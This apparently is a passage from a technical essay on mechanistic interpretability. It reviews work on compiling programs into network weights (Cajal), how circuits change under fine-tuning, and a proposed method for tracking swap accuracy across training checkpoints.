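A developer could protect a program by keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the network trains. Cajal, a small programming language, does this with fragments of a program, which can have gaps between them for a trained network to fill. The program survives because training can't change its weights, but it is an open question whether the network learns to use it.

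Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network had to return an image unchanged if it showed a 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. They compiled only the choice between the two cases:

$$\text{output} = \alpha_1\, x + \alpha_2\, T(x).$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $T$ is a trained network that draws a 1. Another trained network checks the image and outputs $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$, which should be $(1, 0)$ if the image shows a 1 and $(0, 1)$ otherwise. The path that returns $x$ unchanged stays fixed. The compiled version blends the two branches because an "if" that picked only one would give the checking network no useful gradient.

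A plain network of similar size learned to output the same 1 for every image. The network with the compiled choice learned to return images of 1s nearly unchanged. It overused the fixed path on every kind of image in the first 100 steps, had stopped using it by step 150, and slowly began to use it again for 1s over the rest of the 3,000 steps.

An intervention supports the claim that the trained network used the fragment as intended. The network failed to return one image of a 1 that looked somewhat like a 2. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues found that the checking network had classified the image as another digit. When they changed the checking network's output to the value it gives for other 1s, the full network returned the original image. They describe this intervention for only one image, but it is the kind of evidence that is missing for GPT-2's bracket counts.

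Their second task was to say whether two digits were both even or both odd. Each digit has its own trained network, which outputs two numbers, $(e, o)$, for even and odd. The compiled fragment combines them:

$$\text{yes} = e_1 e_2 + o_1 o_2, \qquad \text{no} = e_1 o_2 + o_1 e_2.$$

A control replaced the fragment with a randomly initialized, trainable linear map from the same four products to the two answers. It did slightly worse than the compiled version but better than a plain network. The map adds only eight weights to learn, so most of the benefit may come from having two separate digit networks and multiplying their outputs.

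The inputs to a fixed fragment can also change meaning while the compiled program stays intact. If both digit networks swapped "even" and "odd", every answer would stay the same, but a developer who read $e_1$ as "the first digit is even" would be wrong every time.

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, extended Cajal to loops. In the main task, the network must blur an image of the digit $n$ exactly $n$ times. The compiled loop computes

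$$\text{output} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} n_k\, B^k x,$$

where $B$ is one round of blurring and the ten numbers $n_k$ say how much weight each number of rounds receives. Training determines both $B$ and the network that produces the $n_k$. For a 3, $n_3$ should be 1 and the rest 0, which leaves $B^3 x$.

The control again replaced the compiled map with a random matrix, and it learned the task about as well as the compiled loop. A plain convolutional network did not, and blurred all digits by similar amounts. The control's success is less surprising than it seems, because its matrix has room for a separate transformation for each digit:

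$$\text{output} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} n_k\, W_k x.$$

Training can set $W_3$ to three rounds of blurring without any loop. With 784 pixels, that takes about 6 million weights, while the loop reuses a single $B$. The experiment did not include digits or numbers of rounds outside the training range, where the two approaches might have differed. The loop was less stable early on, because repeating a badly scaled blur makes the output grow very large.

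In a second task, the network had to return even digits unchanged and blur only odd ones. The compiled version had the best image quality on this task, mainly because it already contained the path for returning an image. Its blurring was about as good as before.

*Compiling to transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies Cajal to transformers. It compiles a program into an attention head, then trains the transformer, which can learn to use the program. The program reverses its input under a certain condition. Interpretability researchers would then know part of the mechanism in a network that gradient descent has otherwise shaped. However, the program wasn't added to a language model that had already been pretrained, so the experiments don't show what would happen in GPT-2.

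### Following circuits through fine-tuning

Nobody knows a pretrained model's mechanism in advance, so studies of these models have to estimate it both before and after further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences like "John gave the drink to". Further training on this task strengthened the existing circuit and added no new mechanism, even in longer runs. It also strengthened some attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

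GPT-2 was already good at that task, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly at first. They fine-tuned it with LoRA and extracted a circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest estimated importance. The circuit's components stayed fairly similar, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, relative to the size of the original circuit. Most of the rewiring was in the middle layers, and it slowed as accuracy levelled off.

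The two results are compatible if training builds on a mechanism that works and rewires one that does not. But the amount of rewiring is uncertain, because a tiny change in a connection's score can move it into or out of the top 5%. The circuits also reproduced most of the model's behaviour before fine-tuning, when many of its answers were wrong. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour without carrying out the intended algorithm, and a stable circuit does not necessarily show that the algorithm survived training.

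*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) found that circuits located in Mistral-7B before fine-tuning imperfectly predicted those found afterwards. The paper's method, which is meant to anticipate the effect of training, predicted the later circuits better on four tasks. This is a reason to repeat the mechanism tests on an installed program after every round of fine-tuning, even if the model passed them before.

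### Swap accuracy at every checkpoint

No one appears to have retrained a Strict IIT model on a new task and then repeated its swap tests. Vergara-Browne and Soto also report no further training of their distilled GPT-2. The evidence on whether an installed algorithm survives later training is therefore indirect for both methods.

A direct measurement would track interchange intervention accuracy during the new training. At each checkpoint, the researcher would repeat the same set of swaps, using the alignment from before retraining. Half of the swaps should change the program's answer. The variables may also move to other directions during training, so the researcher should repeat the test with a linear map fitted afresh to the compiled model's states at each checkpoint. Together with ordinary accuracy, this gives three curves:

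| Ordinary answers | Swaps, original map | Swaps, new map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model still runs the program |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The variables have moved |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model has switched to another method |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The program is gone, or a wrapper hides it |

Checking the program's next step inside the model could separate the two explanations in the last row. Suppose a researcher swaps a square-bracket difference of 0 into the run on "[[()" and leaves every other variable unchanged, including the flag for a nonzero difference. If the flag decoded with the map after the next layer is 0, that layer has responded to the new difference as the program would, even if the model's final answer is wrong. If the flag is still 1, that step of the program has probably stopped working. A short round of reverse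 fine-tuning would provide a second check.

Measuring only at the beginning and end of later training could miss changes in between. The network in *Compiling to linear neurons* stopped using its fixed path by step 150 and resumed using it later, so early checkpoints should be close together. Jain and colleagues' results are also a reason to test several learning rates and at least two kinds of new data, such as ordinary text and a related task with a cue. For example, a GPT-2 that counts x's could learn to count y's in strings that always have one more y than x, so the x count is a cue to the answer.

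*PLOT* (2026) notes that high swap accuracy supports the match between program and network on the pairs tested but does not prove that the match is exact. This limit would apply even if accuracy stayed at 100% throughout later training, so the test set needs strings unlike those in either round of training.

The Strict IIT models are the easiest place to start, because Gupta and colleagues trained them until every swap on the validation data gave the expected result. Any later failures on the same data would be due to the new training. These models are tiny networks with one task each, so they could show whether a program survives learning a second program, but not whether it survives fine-tuning on ordinary text. To test that, researchers would need the distilled GPT-2, and they would have to measure its accuracy on the swaps before retraining it.
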